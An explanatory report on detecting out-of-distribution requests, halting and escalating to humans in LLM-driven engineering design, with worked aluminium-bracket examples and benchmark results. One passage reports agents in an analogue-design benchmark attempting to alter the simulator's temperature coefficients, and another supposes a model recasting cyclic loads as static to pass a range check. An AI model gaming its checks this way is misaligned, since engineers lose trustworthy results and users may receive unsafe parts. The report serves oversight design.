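# Out-of-distribution halts and human escalation in LLM-driven engineering design

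## How LLM-driven design systems work and where unfamiliar inputs cause harm

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, computing a probability for every possible next fragment and picking one. Engineers have started to connect these models to their design software. In an LLM-driven design system, the model interprets a request written in ordinary language, calls engineering tools and produces an artefact such as a drawing, circuit description, parts list or fabrication file.

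An LLM-driven design system will often produce an artefact even when a request falls outside anything its builders trained or tested it on. A safeguard against this needs an approved range, which is a written set of conditions under which the system may proceed without a human, and a way to detect departures from that range. A halt prevents further automated steps until a stated condition holds, and escalation passes the halted case, with its evidence, to a named person who has authority to decide. Few studies have measured such halts in engineering design, but there is much better evidence, from design work itself, on how the systems fail.

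### One request, from text to artefact

*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that starts from sentences like "Design a lightweight and efficient UAV wing" (a UAV is a drone). A coordinating LLM, called the Chief Engineer, extracts objectives, constraints and criteria for success from the sentence. The sentence gives no payload, speed or temperature, so most of the numbers that determine the design have to come from elsewhere, such as the platform's reference documents or the model's own recall.

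Next, the coordinating model plans a grid of cases to simulate (wing cross-sections, flow speeds, angles of attack) and assigns each job to a specialised agent, an LLM with its own tools. The agents call conventional programs: FreeCAD for geometry, Gmsh to divide the geometry into a mesh of small cells, OpenFOAM for airflow, and CalculiX for stress. The agents pass results as files, so the structural agent reads its loads from a file that the airflow simulation produced. Checks follow, for example on mesh quality. In a company, someone would then order the material or issue the drawing. This step is the release point, after which the artefact leaves the system.

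Across more than 400 configurations Xu and colleagues report no meshing failures, no convergence problems and no manual interventions, and they conclude that the framework is trustworthy. That doesn't follow. Those are all failures that the software can report. A silent error is a wrong result that raises no software error and looks normal, and 400 clean runs are compatible with any number of them. (A solver with the wrong air density will usually converge just as well.)

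### A probabilistic model on top of deterministic tools

The wing example combines two different kinds of software. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes this split for the structural analysis of jet engine parts. The LLM layer is probabilistic because the model samples each fragment of its output, so identical requests can produce different responses. Below it are deterministic tools, such as solvers, databases and rule checkers, which give the same output for the same input. The model generates a tool's name and arguments, but the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model generates its next step. *DUCTILE* requires verified tools to do the safety and engineering computations, while the LLM only orchestrates the tools and writes code.

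Checking each candidate design with engineering tools is sensible, but defenders of this approach sometimes overstate what it guarantees. In *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, a survey of automated chip design, Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that the final output is not probabilistic, because every candidate has to pass the compiler, the timing analysis and the design rule checks. That is true for the properties these checks test, if the inputs are right. But the model writes many of the inputs or decides where they come from. And a customer's load file that switches from SI to imperial units, as in the DUCTILE industrial case, can go through a conventional script without raising an error.

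Pradas-Gómez and colleagues illustrate the problem with an engineer who asks for the yield strength (the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently) of the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V at 400 °C. Without a tool call, the model answers with a room-temperature value, about 880 megapascals (MPa). When it calls a materials database with both the alloy and the temperature, the answer is about 620 MPa. The recalled figure therefore overstates the strength by 42% (880/620 ≈ 1.42). The example is an illustration, not a measurement of any particular model.

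Now suppose that a bracket at 400 °C carries a peak stress of 700 MPa. It has a margin of about 26% if its yield strength is 880 MPa, but it yields if its strength is 620 MPa. In an ordinary linear analysis, the solver returns 700 MPa either way because yield strength does not enter the calculation. A check against 880 MPa therefore passes a bracket that is too weak, even though every deterministic step has worked correctly.

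The database solves this only if the model calls it and passes the right temperature. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments by generating text, so it can get either wrong. If it passed the wrong temperature, the database would return an accurate value for that temperature instead of the one the design needs.

### Unfamiliar to which component?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a component when it is unlike the data on which the builders trained or checked that component. Even an input about a common material such as titanium can therefore be OOD. For example, a temperature of 400 °C may be routine for the materials database but lie outside the cases on which anyone has checked the language model. A company's in-house procedure is routine for its engineers, but Pradas-Gómez and colleagues point out that an externally developed model has no built-in knowledge of it. Outsiders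 rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, so most firms can only compare an input with the cases they have checked.

Esfandiari, Rego and colleagues (2025) encountered a shift of this kind in *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on synthetic layouts to place the transistors of an analogue circuit compactly, without overlaps and as symmetrically as possible. The model met these conditions on synthetic test circuits. When they gave it real netlists (text descriptions of a circuit's components and connections) in a slightly different format, the layouts stayed compact, but transistors overlapped significantly and the symmetry was lost. Results were better for circuits with few transistors than for larger ones.

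Experts told Esfandiari and colleagues that real layouts are often somewhat asymmetrical, so the synthetic data had been too symmetrical. The team let about 20% of the new training samples break symmetry, dropped the integer grid, moved to the larger GPT-oss-20B and had it place all the transistors at once. This mostly worked on real netlists, with one tiny overlap visible. The evidence is thin because the team shows only a handful of layouts and gives no failure rates. They also changed the data, the model and the method together, so nobody can say which change caused the improvement. The new data also imitated real circuits, so the fix was partly to move the training distribution closer to the inputs that had caused trouble.

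*Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (2026) similarly found that existing fine-tuned models generalised poorly when asked for other circuits. Larger general-purpose models avoided the basic mistakes, but a netlist from Gemini-Pro left two nodes unconnected.

### What the EngDesign benchmark measured

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark that can be used to measure how often LLMs fail at design tasks. It has 101 tasks in nine domains: operating systems, computer architecture, control, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analogue integrated circuits, robotics and signal processing. Each task comes with a reference design that meets every requirement, so all of them can be solved. The model returns its design in a fixed format, and a script extracts the parameters or code and runs a test, often a simulation, such as a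 circuit simulator for a circuit or finite element analysis for a structure. The script outputs a pass or fail result, a score out of 100 and a log.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average pass rate of 34.38%, and no model passed any of the five analogue tasks. When the researchers fed evaluation results back to the models, o3 reached almost 60% after ten rounds on a subset of 71 tasks, but the analogue designs still failed.

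The error analysis has aged better. Guo and colleagues labelled the failures of three models by hand, with five named categories and a remainder:

- *Domain knowledge errors*, where the model lacks engineering knowledge that the task needs.
- *Constraint violations*, where the design breaks a limit that the task states.
- *Overreliance on prior knowledge*, where the model applies a memorised pattern or textbook solution without adapting it.
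- *Hallucination*, where it fabricates equations, parameters or designs.
- *Computation errors*, where the method is right and the arithmetic is wrong.

The titanium answer is a clear example of overreliance on prior knowledge. That category made up 18.8% of the labels for o4-mini, 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Missing domain knowledge and broken constraints were more common, together making up roughly 55–67%, and computation errors never exceeded 9%.

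These percentages are shares of labels rather than tasks, and one failed design could have several labels. Guo and colleagues count 111 labels across 70 failed o4-mini tasks on their project page. The 18.8% for overreliance is therefore about 21 labels, and if no task has the same label twice, overreliance played a part in around 30% of o4-mini's failures. The labels don't record how unfamiliar each task was to the model, so they don't show how many of the failures were OOD.

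### Newer results

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, reran 92 of the EngDesign tasks with models from late 2025. On the 45 tasks that need the simulation package MATLAB, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 45.6 points from text alone and 55.7 when it could execute code. Over all 92 tasks, code execution raised its average only from 48.5 to 50.5. These averages include partial credit, so they are not comparable with o3's pass rate.

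Analogue design has changed the most. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) set 50 transistor-level tasks, written by 17 chip designers, and gave each agent two hours and a circuit simulator. Pass rates ranged from 8.0% to 78.0%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. These results aren't directly comparable with EngDesign's score of zero because the tasks differ and the agents had tools, but that zero is no longer current.

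Of the 1,388 unsuccessful attempts in that benchmark, the verifier rejected only 24 as illegal circuits. In the other 1,364, the circuit missed the electrical specification or its simulation failed outright. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once but only 18 in all three attempts, so one good run is weak evidence about the next. The benchmark's designers also had to protect the simulator's process data after their review uncovered attempts to alter its temperature coefficients, because a deterministic tool gives dependable answers only while the model cannot change what the tool relies on.

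*SimuVerity* (2026) tested six agent systems on building models in Simulink, a graphical simulation environment, and checked separately whether the models ran and whether they were correct. The systems delivered a model in 84.43% of runs, the model executed in 68.65%, and it passed the engineering gate in 47.85%. The last two figures differ by about 21 points because some models executed but failed the gate, and without that check their errors could go unnoticed.

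The best systems score around half on broader benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 50.6% on the 85 tasks of *PLE* (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 leads *OWE-Bench* (2026) with 54.6%. In *EngiWorld* (2026), all seven models scored zero on 129 of 306 professional engineering tasks. Progress also varies by task. On *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.03%, compared with 50.86% for its predecessor, Opus 5, in the same agent software, but the gain was 22.02 points for rebuilding parts from engineering drawings and only 1.39 for creating them from text. An operator who widened the approved range because of the overall score would be relying on an improvement that was very small for text requests.

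All these scores measure how good the submitted work is. Whether anything could have flagged the bad submissions in advance is a separate question.

### Why a fluent answer gives no warning

The model generates every response the same way. It takes the text so far, computes a distribution over the next fragment, samples one, appends it and repeats until it samples a stop marker. No step compares the request with the training data. The model can always compute a distribution, so it still responds to an unfamiliar request, usually in well-formed text because that is what it learned to produce. An answer's fluency reflects how closely it fits the patterns of earlier text. The figure of 880 MPa presumably fits them very well, since people mostly quote the alloy's strength at room temperature.

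Signs of trouble sometimes appear during a run. In a sample output that Esfandiari and colleagues print, GPT-oss-20B starts from 21 transistors, recounts to 24, and later gives up on calculating the positions with code and approximates them instead. An engineer who read that would want to check the layout. But a second language model extracts the coordinates from such output, so the next tool receives only a list of numbers, without the recount.

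A model can also return control to the user, such as when it lacks critical information. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues explain that this decision depends on the model's training and its input text, so it is a sampled output like any other. In the titanium case, the request is complete. It includes both the alloy and the temperature, and nothing in its wording prompts the model to ask a question. This is a reason to enforce a halt from outside the model instead of relying on the model to stop.

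### Why errors cost more after release

Before the release point, a wrong artefact is still only a file, so the engineer can correct the strength value and rerun the comparison, losing an afternoon at worst. Zang and colleagues describe agents that run their scripts in an isolated environment with checkpoints, so the system can roll back a destructive step. Checkpoints can't undo what a foundry or machine shop has already made. Esfandiari and colleagues note that if a design breaks a foundry's layout rules, the stresses of manufacturing can break some of the devices. By then the customer is already paying for the wafers.

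Other people's work also depends on the artefact. A load file feeds a stress analysis, the stress analysis supports a certification claim, and a supplier quotes against the drawing. Someone who later discovers the 880 has to trace every result that used it, including results at other companies. How much this multiplies the cost depends on the product, and any general figure would be a guess.

According to a 2025 survey by Zang and colleagues, no LLM-based agent had yet taken an industrial-grade chip all the way to manufacture without a human in the loop. That person can help only if a suspect design reaches them before they sign off on it and is marked as different from the routine designs around it.

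## Defining which requests may run without a human

Before an LLM-driven design system goes into use, someone has to decide which requests it may complete by itself. The approved range records that decision. In an invented example, a company has an assistant that designs aluminium brackets. Its engineers have approved the assistant for static loads of 0.2 to 5 kN (1 kN is roughly the weight of 100 kg), spans of 50 to 300 mm, temperatures of −40 to 80 °C, and two alloys, 6061-T6 and 7075-T6 (the number identifies the alloy and T6 its heat treatment). A customer asks for a bracket that will carry 3 kN of cyclic load at 150 °C.

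### What a request can fall outside

A request can be unlike the language model's training text. Users of closed models can't inspect that text, and access to it wouldn't give them a usable limit, because a model can get even a common topic wrong, as in the titanium example.

A request can also be unlike the data behind a surrogate model, which is a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation. The company is better placed to check this, because it often ran the simulations itself and can look at the inputs. But the data has no sharp boundary. Suppose the bracket surrogate's training set covers the full range of loads and the full range of spans, but includes hardly any brackets that combine a heavy load with a long span. For a bracket fixed at one end, the bending moment is load times span, so 5 kN at 300 mm produces 1,500 N·m, compared with 10 N·m for 0.2 kN at 50 mm. The 5 kN load and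 the 300 mm span are each within range, yet the training set may contain nothing like the combination. Detecting this requires a measure of statistical distance from the training data.

Finally, a request can fall outside the conditions for which engineers validated the tools, rules and methods. A static stress check assumes a constant load, a materials table stops at some temperature, and an edition of a design standard covers only certain joints. People set these limits deliberately and state them in units, so a company can copy them into a file and use ordinary code to check each request against them. The same request gets the same result every time, and an auditor can repeat the check without access to the model.

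Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for LLM agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They argue that an OOD detector flags inputs that deviate from the training data but doesn't determine whether the system is inside the conditions under which its guarantees hold. They want a deterministic yes-or-no check of those conditions, with any uncertainty handled upstream. Their position paper uses a care robot as its main example and reports no measurements from design work.

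### Familiar requests and validated ones

The bracket request shows that a language model's training data can cover subjects the assistant's engineers have not validated. Fatigue (cracking under repeated load) and the behaviour of aluminium at high temperature are both textbook subjects, so the model has probably had plenty of both in its training data and will write a fluent answer. The engineers, however, have only validated static checks up to 80 °C.

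A request can also be unusual even though every condition is within the approved range. For example, someone might want a 6061-T6 bracket for a beehive scale, with a static load of 0.6 kN, a span of 120 mm and a temperature of 40 °C. The training data may contain nothing like that request, but the validated tools will calculate the stress as well as they would for any other bracket. The model is more likely to misread the odd wording, so the text needs a separate check. A detector that relied only on familiarity would wrongly halt this request and let the fatigue bracket through.

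### The precedent from automated driving

Developers of automated vehicles have had to write down such limits for years, and they call them the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a mapped-out area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The conditions can also require something to be absent, such as road works.

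Under guidance from the University of York, a developer then has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and, when that happens, either returns control to a human or reaches a state of minimum risk. If the developer can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further. ISO 34503, whose scope iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* reproduces, adds a hierarchy of conditions and sets requirements for the format in which developers write them.

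### The precedent from chemistry

Regulators face a similar problem with (quantitative) structure-activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, models, which predict a chemical's properties, such as toxicity, from its molecular structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) set out five conditions for their regulatory use. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of performance and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. According to the explanatory notes, the domain must be defined because these models are reductionist and so can make reliable predictions only for certain structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action.

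Two decades of use showed that even a valid model can make unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has assessors check each prediction as well as the model. They ask whether the input is correct, the substance is within the applicability domain, the prediction is reliable, and the prediction suits the regulatory purpose.

In one of its examples, a developer defines a model's domain by ranges of physical properties and limits it to certain classes of organic chemicals. Assessors should normally disregard a prediction for a substance from another class, even when all its physical properties are in range. Similarly, a load of 3 kN is in the middle of the bracket assistant's range but is the wrong kind of load.

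A vehicle developer chooses the operating conditions and then has to demonstrate safety within them, whereas an applicability domain depends on the model's data and comes with a stated reliability. The OECD also recognises intermediate cases, such as substances near the edge of the domain, and leaves those to a further assessment of reliability. An approved range for design can borrow from both precedents. Engineers choose the range, as they would an ODD, and should cite the evidence for each limit, as they would for an applicability domain. When a request falls outside the range, the design system should follow the vehicle precedent and halt, rather than just flag the request and carry on.

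Both methods depend on a correct description of the situation. In an LLM-driven design system, the model usually extracts details such as "3 kN" and "cyclic" from the customer's sentence, so a range check can pass a bad request if the extraction is wrong.

### Writing the approved range

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give a compact notation for the scope of an agent *D*:

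*S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)*

*T* is how much the agent does without approval, *O* is its operational design domain, *A⁺* and *A⁻* are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* is the set of controls that contain the agent. The claim that the agent works within this scope can be tested, and it fails if, for example, the agent proceeds after leaving its domain. The scheme is a working draft for banks, and Hsu and colleagues say that experts would need to write the domain categories for other fields. For a bracket, most of the work would be defining *O*.

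The first step is to give each quantity a unit and a definition. A load of "3,000" is within the 5 kN limit if the unit is newtons, but in pounds-force it is 13.3 kN, far outside the limit. The definitions must specify whether the 5 kN is the load before or after the safety factor, and whether 80 °C is the temperature of the part or of the room. Validating slightly beyond each limit, perhaps to 90 °C here, helps prevent a small error near the edge from causing harm. Combinations such as a heavy load on a long span need their own limits or checks.

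The range of requests that may run without a human should list each alloy with its heat treatment and, where it matters, the product form and thickness. Typical handbook values for the yield strength of 6061 aluminum are 276 MPa in the T6 condition and 55 MPa when annealed (softened by heating), so a request that specifies only "6061" leaves the strength uncertain by a factor of five.

The load type "static" needs a definition too. A shelf bracket loaded every morning for ten years goes through about 3,650 cycles, and an engineer has to decide whether that still counts as static. The range should also list conditions that must be absent, such as vibration, welds or salt water. If a request mentions a condition that no field covers, the system should treat the request as outside the range.

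The definition should also list standards and methods, each with its edition or revision. In the industrial case that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues describe, the customer asked, separately from the load data, for a factor of 1.04 on all forces in one direction. A pipeline that left out the factor would have produced forces about 4% too low in that direction without raising an error. If a request includes a correction or method that the approved revision doesn't contain, an engineer should review it.

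Tool versions also belong in the range, because validation evidence applies only to the software that the engineers tested. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues pin the versions of the model and tools, and give every tool a fixed contract for file paths, formats and units. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by its model version, surrounding software, tool catalogue, access rights, operating environment, accountable owner and date. By that definition, the bracket assistant with a new solver would count as a different deployment, even if the customer noticed no change.

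Allowed actions are listed separately. The bracket assistant might be allowed to propose a geometry, run the solver and save a draft drawing, but not to order material, issue the drawing or edit the materials table. Hsu and colleagues want shared agent platforms to make forbidden actions unavailable in software, because a written policy alone doesn't prevent them. Bensalem and colleagues would also limit how long a run can last before a checkpoint. One prohibition specific to language models is that the model must not alter the extracted conditions after the range check. Otherwise it could recast 3 kN of cyclic load as an "equivalent" static load, and the request would pass.

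A request may also omit fields, as the drone wing request omits payload and speed. If the bracket assistant assumed 20 °C whenever a customer left out the temperature, those requests would pass the temperature check even when the bracket was for an engine bay. The model should therefore never fill in a missing value from memory. The system should ask for the value or halt, unless the approved range includes a default that an engineer has judged safe.

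### The 3 kN request, worked through

Suppose the customer also specifies 6061-T6 and a span of 180 mm. The comparison then looks like this:

| Condition | Approved range | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load size | 0.2 to 5 kN | 3 kN | Inside |
| Load type | Static | Cyclic | Outside |
| Span | 50 to 300 mm | 180 mm | Inside |
| Temperature | −40 to 80 °C | 150 °C | Outside |
| Alloy | 6061-T6 or 7075-T6 | 6061-T6 | Inside |

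The request fails because it must meet every condition. Averaging the five rows would give a score of 60% and hide the problem.

The material data show what the halt prevents. The yield strength of 6061-T6 falls from 276 MPa at room temperature to 214 MPa at about 150 °C, a loss of 22%. For 7075-T6 it falls from 503 to 186 MPa, a loss of 63%, so the alloy that is much stronger at room temperature becomes the weaker of the two. At 100 °C the losses are only 5% and 11%, which makes 80 °C a reasonable upper limit. (Both alloys get slightly stronger in the cold, so the limit of −40 °C has to rest on something else, such as the coldest case that anyone has checked.)

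These are typical handbook values for long exposure, the lowest strengths for up to 10,000 hours at temperature. Strength after short exposure can be very different. Mississippi State University's *Aluminum Alloys and their Classification* lists a 19% drop in the compressive yield strength of 7075-T6, from 67 to 54 ksi (462 to 372 MPa), after two hours at 300 °F (149 °C). For 6061-T6 the loss is 16% after half an hour, not far from the long-term figure. The comparison is rough because the long-exposure values are for tension, but anyone designing a 7075-T6 bracket for 150 °C needs to know how long it will stay hot. The request doesn't include the exposure time, and the approved range has no field for it because it isn't needed below 80 °C.

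Suppose the assistant's design has a peak stress of 120 MPa. The safety factor is 2.3 against the room-temperature yield strength and 1.8 against the strength at 150 °C, which the assistant should use, so the static check passes either way. But 6061-T6 has a fatigue strength of about 97 MPa at 500 million cycles in room-temperature tests with fully reversed loading. If the bracket's load swings between +3 and −3 kN often enough, the bracket will probably crack even at room temperature.

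Heat makes this worse, but how much is uncertain. For 4032-T6, an aluminium alloy used in pistons, the fatigue strength at 500 million cycles falls from 114 MPa at room temperature to 79 MPa at about 150 °C. The same proportional loss would take 6061-T6 to about 67 MPa, but that is a guess from a different alloy and too uncertain to design to. The answer also depends on the number of cycles and on whether the load reverses or only goes from zero to 3 kN, which an engineer would have to ask about. Correct material data would not fix this request, because the assistant would still be running the wrong kind of check.

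### How wide should the range be?

The OECD notes that a narrower applicability domain generally gives better model performance. It also takes less work to validate. The bracket range covers two alloys and three numerical quantities (load, span and temperature), each with a low and a high limit. Checking every combination of the extremes for both alloys takes 2³ × 2 = 16 cases. Because the model's output varies, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend repeating each case at least ten times before deployment, for a total of at least 160 runs.

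Approving cyclic loads at 150 °C would require raising the temperature limit from 80 °C and adding at least three quantities to the definition, namely the time at temperature, the number of cycles and the ratio of the lowest to the highest load. With six quantities there are 2⁶ × 2 = 128 combinations, or 1,280 runs, and these test only combinations of extreme values. A well-chosen sample could reduce the number of runs, but somebody would also have to validate a fatigue method first.

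Design practice provides a serious argument against a narrow range. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues point out that older rule-based automation works within predefined limits in early design, but is rarely viable in detailed design and certification, where incoming data vary and methods change quickly. In ten repeated runs of their industrial case, the agent correctly handled the imperial units and the 1.04 correction, as well as a new file format and new names for the connection points. A range so narrow that every new file format caused a halt would have removed the main benefit of using a language model.

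This is a good argument for flexibility about how data arrive, but a much weaker one for flexibility about physics. A new file format does not change the bracket, and ordinary code can check unit conversions, whereas a cyclic load changes how the bracket fails. The sensible starting range therefore allows wide variation in formats and names but strictly limits loads, temperatures, materials and methods.

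The engineers can check before launch whether the draft range leaves the assistant enough useful work by comparing it with last year's customer requests. If most of the requests outside the range are for static brackets at 90 °C, raising the temperature limit slightly, after review, would be worth the validation work. If most are fatigue problems, the company would need to add a fatigue method before widening the range.

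## Detecting unfamiliar numbers, materials and shapes

Suppose another customer asks the bracket company for a 6061-T6 bracket to carry a static load of 4 kN over a span of 250 mm at 20 °C. Every value is within the approved range, but nearly all the company's past brackets for heavy loads have been short. Once the language model has split the request into separate fields, ordinary code can compare them with the company's lists and records. The comparisons that need only a written list should run first because they take less work than those that need past cases or trained models.

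### Fields, units and approved lists

A schema specifies the fields in a record and the type of value each may hold. Code can use it to reject a record that lacks a field, contains an unknown one, or has text where a number belongs. The code then checks that each unit is of the right kind (a load in newton-metres is a moment, not a force), converts the value to a standard unit and tests whether it lies within the approved range, which is the only data it needs.

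These checks can't catch a wrong but plausible value. A load of "1,000" is in range whether the customer meant newtons (1 kN) or pounds-force (4.45 kN). One remedy is to make the model quote the text each value came from, and to halt if that text contains no unit.

For materials and parts, the code looks up the full designation in an approved library and halts if there is no exact match. Approximate matching is dangerous because "6061-T4" differs from "6061-T6" by one character, but its typical yield strength is only about half as high. Exact matching causes some false halts, for example on 6061-T651, a stress-relieved version of T6 with practically the same strength. An engineer only has to add it to the library once. The lookup also doesn't check whether an approved material suits the job.

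Range checks become weaker as the number of inputs grows. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and conventional optimisers design aircraft wings described by 38 numbers. They limited each number to 3.5 standardised units either side of zero, a range that includes 93% of the wings in their dataset, but they note that designs within these limits can still extrapolate substantially. The limits form a box with 2³⁸ corners, about 275 billion, so no dataset could have a wing near each of them.

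### Distance to the nearest past cases

A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a new case is from the most similar old ones. The code first standardises each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a difference of 50 mm would count fifty times as much as a difference of 1 kN. It then calculates the distance to every past case and averages the *k* smallest:

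*dₖ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖, summed over the *k* nearest cases *xᵢ*

The method needs a stored set of past cases that someone has checked. The code can find out what distance is normal by measuring how far each past case is from the others, as if that case were new.

A shape has no short list of dimensions to compare, so the code needs an encoder, the part of a neural network that condenses a shape into a vector. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*, Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026) built an encoder-based detector into a system for reducing car drag. An LLM turns design rules into limits on which regions of the body may change, and a surrogate trained on simulated cars from three families predicts the drag. Before optimising a new car, the system calculates its distance to the nearest known car, its mean distance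 to the five nearest, and its highest cosine similarity (closeness in direction) to any known car. It treats the car as OOD if at least two of the three scores fail.

Fan and colleagues tested this on a sedan from a family that was not in the database. Its mean distance to the five nearest cars was 50.6, compared with 36.8 for a familiar sedan, and it failed all three tests. The halt was justified, because the surrogate's mean error was 14.88% on 15 variants of the unfamiliar sedan and only 1.16% on test cars from the three known families. The surrogate also ordered pairs of the unfamiliar variants correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the experiment included only one unfamiliar family, which is too few to estimate the rate of missed cases or false halts.

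An encoder trained to predict drag may also give two shapes nearly the same vector if they differ only in ways that don't affect drag. Distance in that space would be a poor guide to whether a crash-safety surrogate was trained on similar cars.

### Mahalanobis distance and the 4 kN bracket

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the inputs vary together. For a case *x*, with *μ* the mean of the past cases and *Σ* their covariance matrix, which records each input's variance and how each pair varies together, the squared distance is:

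*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

For two inputs with correlation *ρ*, this becomes:

*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the inputs differ from their means.

Suppose the company's past loads have a mean of 2.5 kN and a standard deviation of 1 kN, the spans have a mean of 175 mm and a standard deviation of 50 mm, and their correlation is −0.8. The request for 4 kN at 250 mm is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both inputs, so

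*d*² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5

A request for 4 kN at 100 mm is also 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, but its span is below the mean, which changes the sign of the middle term:

*d*² = (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5

Both requests pass the range checks, but with a 99% limit of 9.21, only the 250 mm bracket is flagged. The correlation implies a typical span of 115 mm at 4 kN, with a standard deviation of 30 mm, so 250 mm is 4.5 standard deviations above the typical span. For a bracket fixed at one end, this load produces a bending moment of 1,000 N·m with a 250 mm span and 400 N·m with a 100 mm span. An average load on an average span produces about 438 N·m.

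The limit of 9.21 is the 99th percentile of the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. If past loads and spans jointly follow a normal distribution, and the company has enough records to estimate the means and covariance accurately, only 1% of ordinary requests exceed the limit. If the distribution is not normal, a multivariate version of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that no more than 2/9.21, or about 22%, exceed it. The company should therefore count how many of its past requests exceed 9.21 before relying on the 1% figure.

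The method needs much more data as inputs are added, because it must estimate five numbers for two inputs and 779 for the 38 inputs of a wing. It also treats the past cases as a single cluster. If the company had made only short brackets for heavy loads and long ones for light loads, the mean would lie in the empty gap between the two groups, and a request there would get a distance near zero. Fan and colleagues use a Mahalanobis score for the optimised car, with one mean and one covariance for all the training cars, but their plot of the encoder's output shows three separate clusters. A nearest-neighbour score would be a useful second check for the car.

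Neither kind of distance is affected by fields left out of its calculation. A 2.5 kN load on a 175 mm span has a Mahalanobis distance of exactly zero even if the load is cyclic, so the range checks are still necessary.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of surrogates trained on the same task from different random starting points. Each one predicts the result for the same design, and the code calculates the variance of the *M* predictions:

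*s*² = Σ (*ŷₘ* − *ȳ*)² / (*M* − 1)

Suppose five surrogates predict peak stresses of 118, 121, 119, 122 and 120 MPa for one bracket, and 96, 131, 118, 142 and 113 MPa for another. Both means are 120 MPa, but the standard deviation is 1.6 MPa for the first bracket and 17.6 MPa for the second, so the second is worth checking.

An ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one surrogate. Its main weakness is that the members can all be wrong in the same way. If none of the training simulations includes buckling, all five surrogates may agree closely on a bracket that buckles. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2025) therefore doesn't treat the spread of its five-member ensemble alone as a calibrated interval.

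Disagreement can also be a false alarm. In one run that Yang and colleagues describe, the main surrogate predicted a lift-to-drag ratio of 24.85 for a wing, while an ensemble the agent had built predicted 22.91. Partly because of this gap, the agent put off testing that family of wings. When it later ran computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the full airflow simulation, the result was 24.89. In another run, an additional model was about 12% too optimistic, while the main surrogate stayed within 0.5%. Disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but a simulation is needed to find out which.

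### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a type of surrogate that returns a variance with every prediction. It uses a kernel *k*, a function that gives the assumed similarity of two inputs and usually falls as they move apart. The variance at a new input *x* is:

*σ*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ (*K* + *σₙ*²*I*)⁻¹ **k**

Here **k** holds the similarities between *x* and the training inputs, *K* holds the similarities among the training inputs, *σₙ*² is the noise variance and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the training cases reduce it. The length scale is the distance over which results are assumed to stay similar. With one noise-free training case and the common squared-exponential kernel, the variance is zero at that case, 63% of its maximum one length scale away, and 98% two length scales away.

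Once the kernel is fixed, the variance formula uses only the inputs, not the simulated results. If a bracket starts to buckle between two closely spaced training cases, the variance there stays small even though the surrogate may be badly wrong. A length scale that is too long makes the variance too small everywhere.

Gaussian processes suit small datasets. For 1,800 simulations, *K* has 3.2 million entries, which is easy to handle. For the 150,000 that Fath Lipaei and colleagues used, it has 22.5 billion entries and takes up 180 gigabytes in double precision, so engineers would need an approximation or a different detector.

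### A test on combustors and aerofoils

De Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk (2026), in *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching*, tested requests close to the edge of the training data, where detection is hardest. They trained a model that generates a design to match any target performance, even when the target is impossible to achieve. For gas-turbine combustors and for aerofoils (wing cross-sections), they compared 2,500 familiar targets with 2,500 OOD targets whose distance from the nearest training example was only 2–8% of the normalised range.

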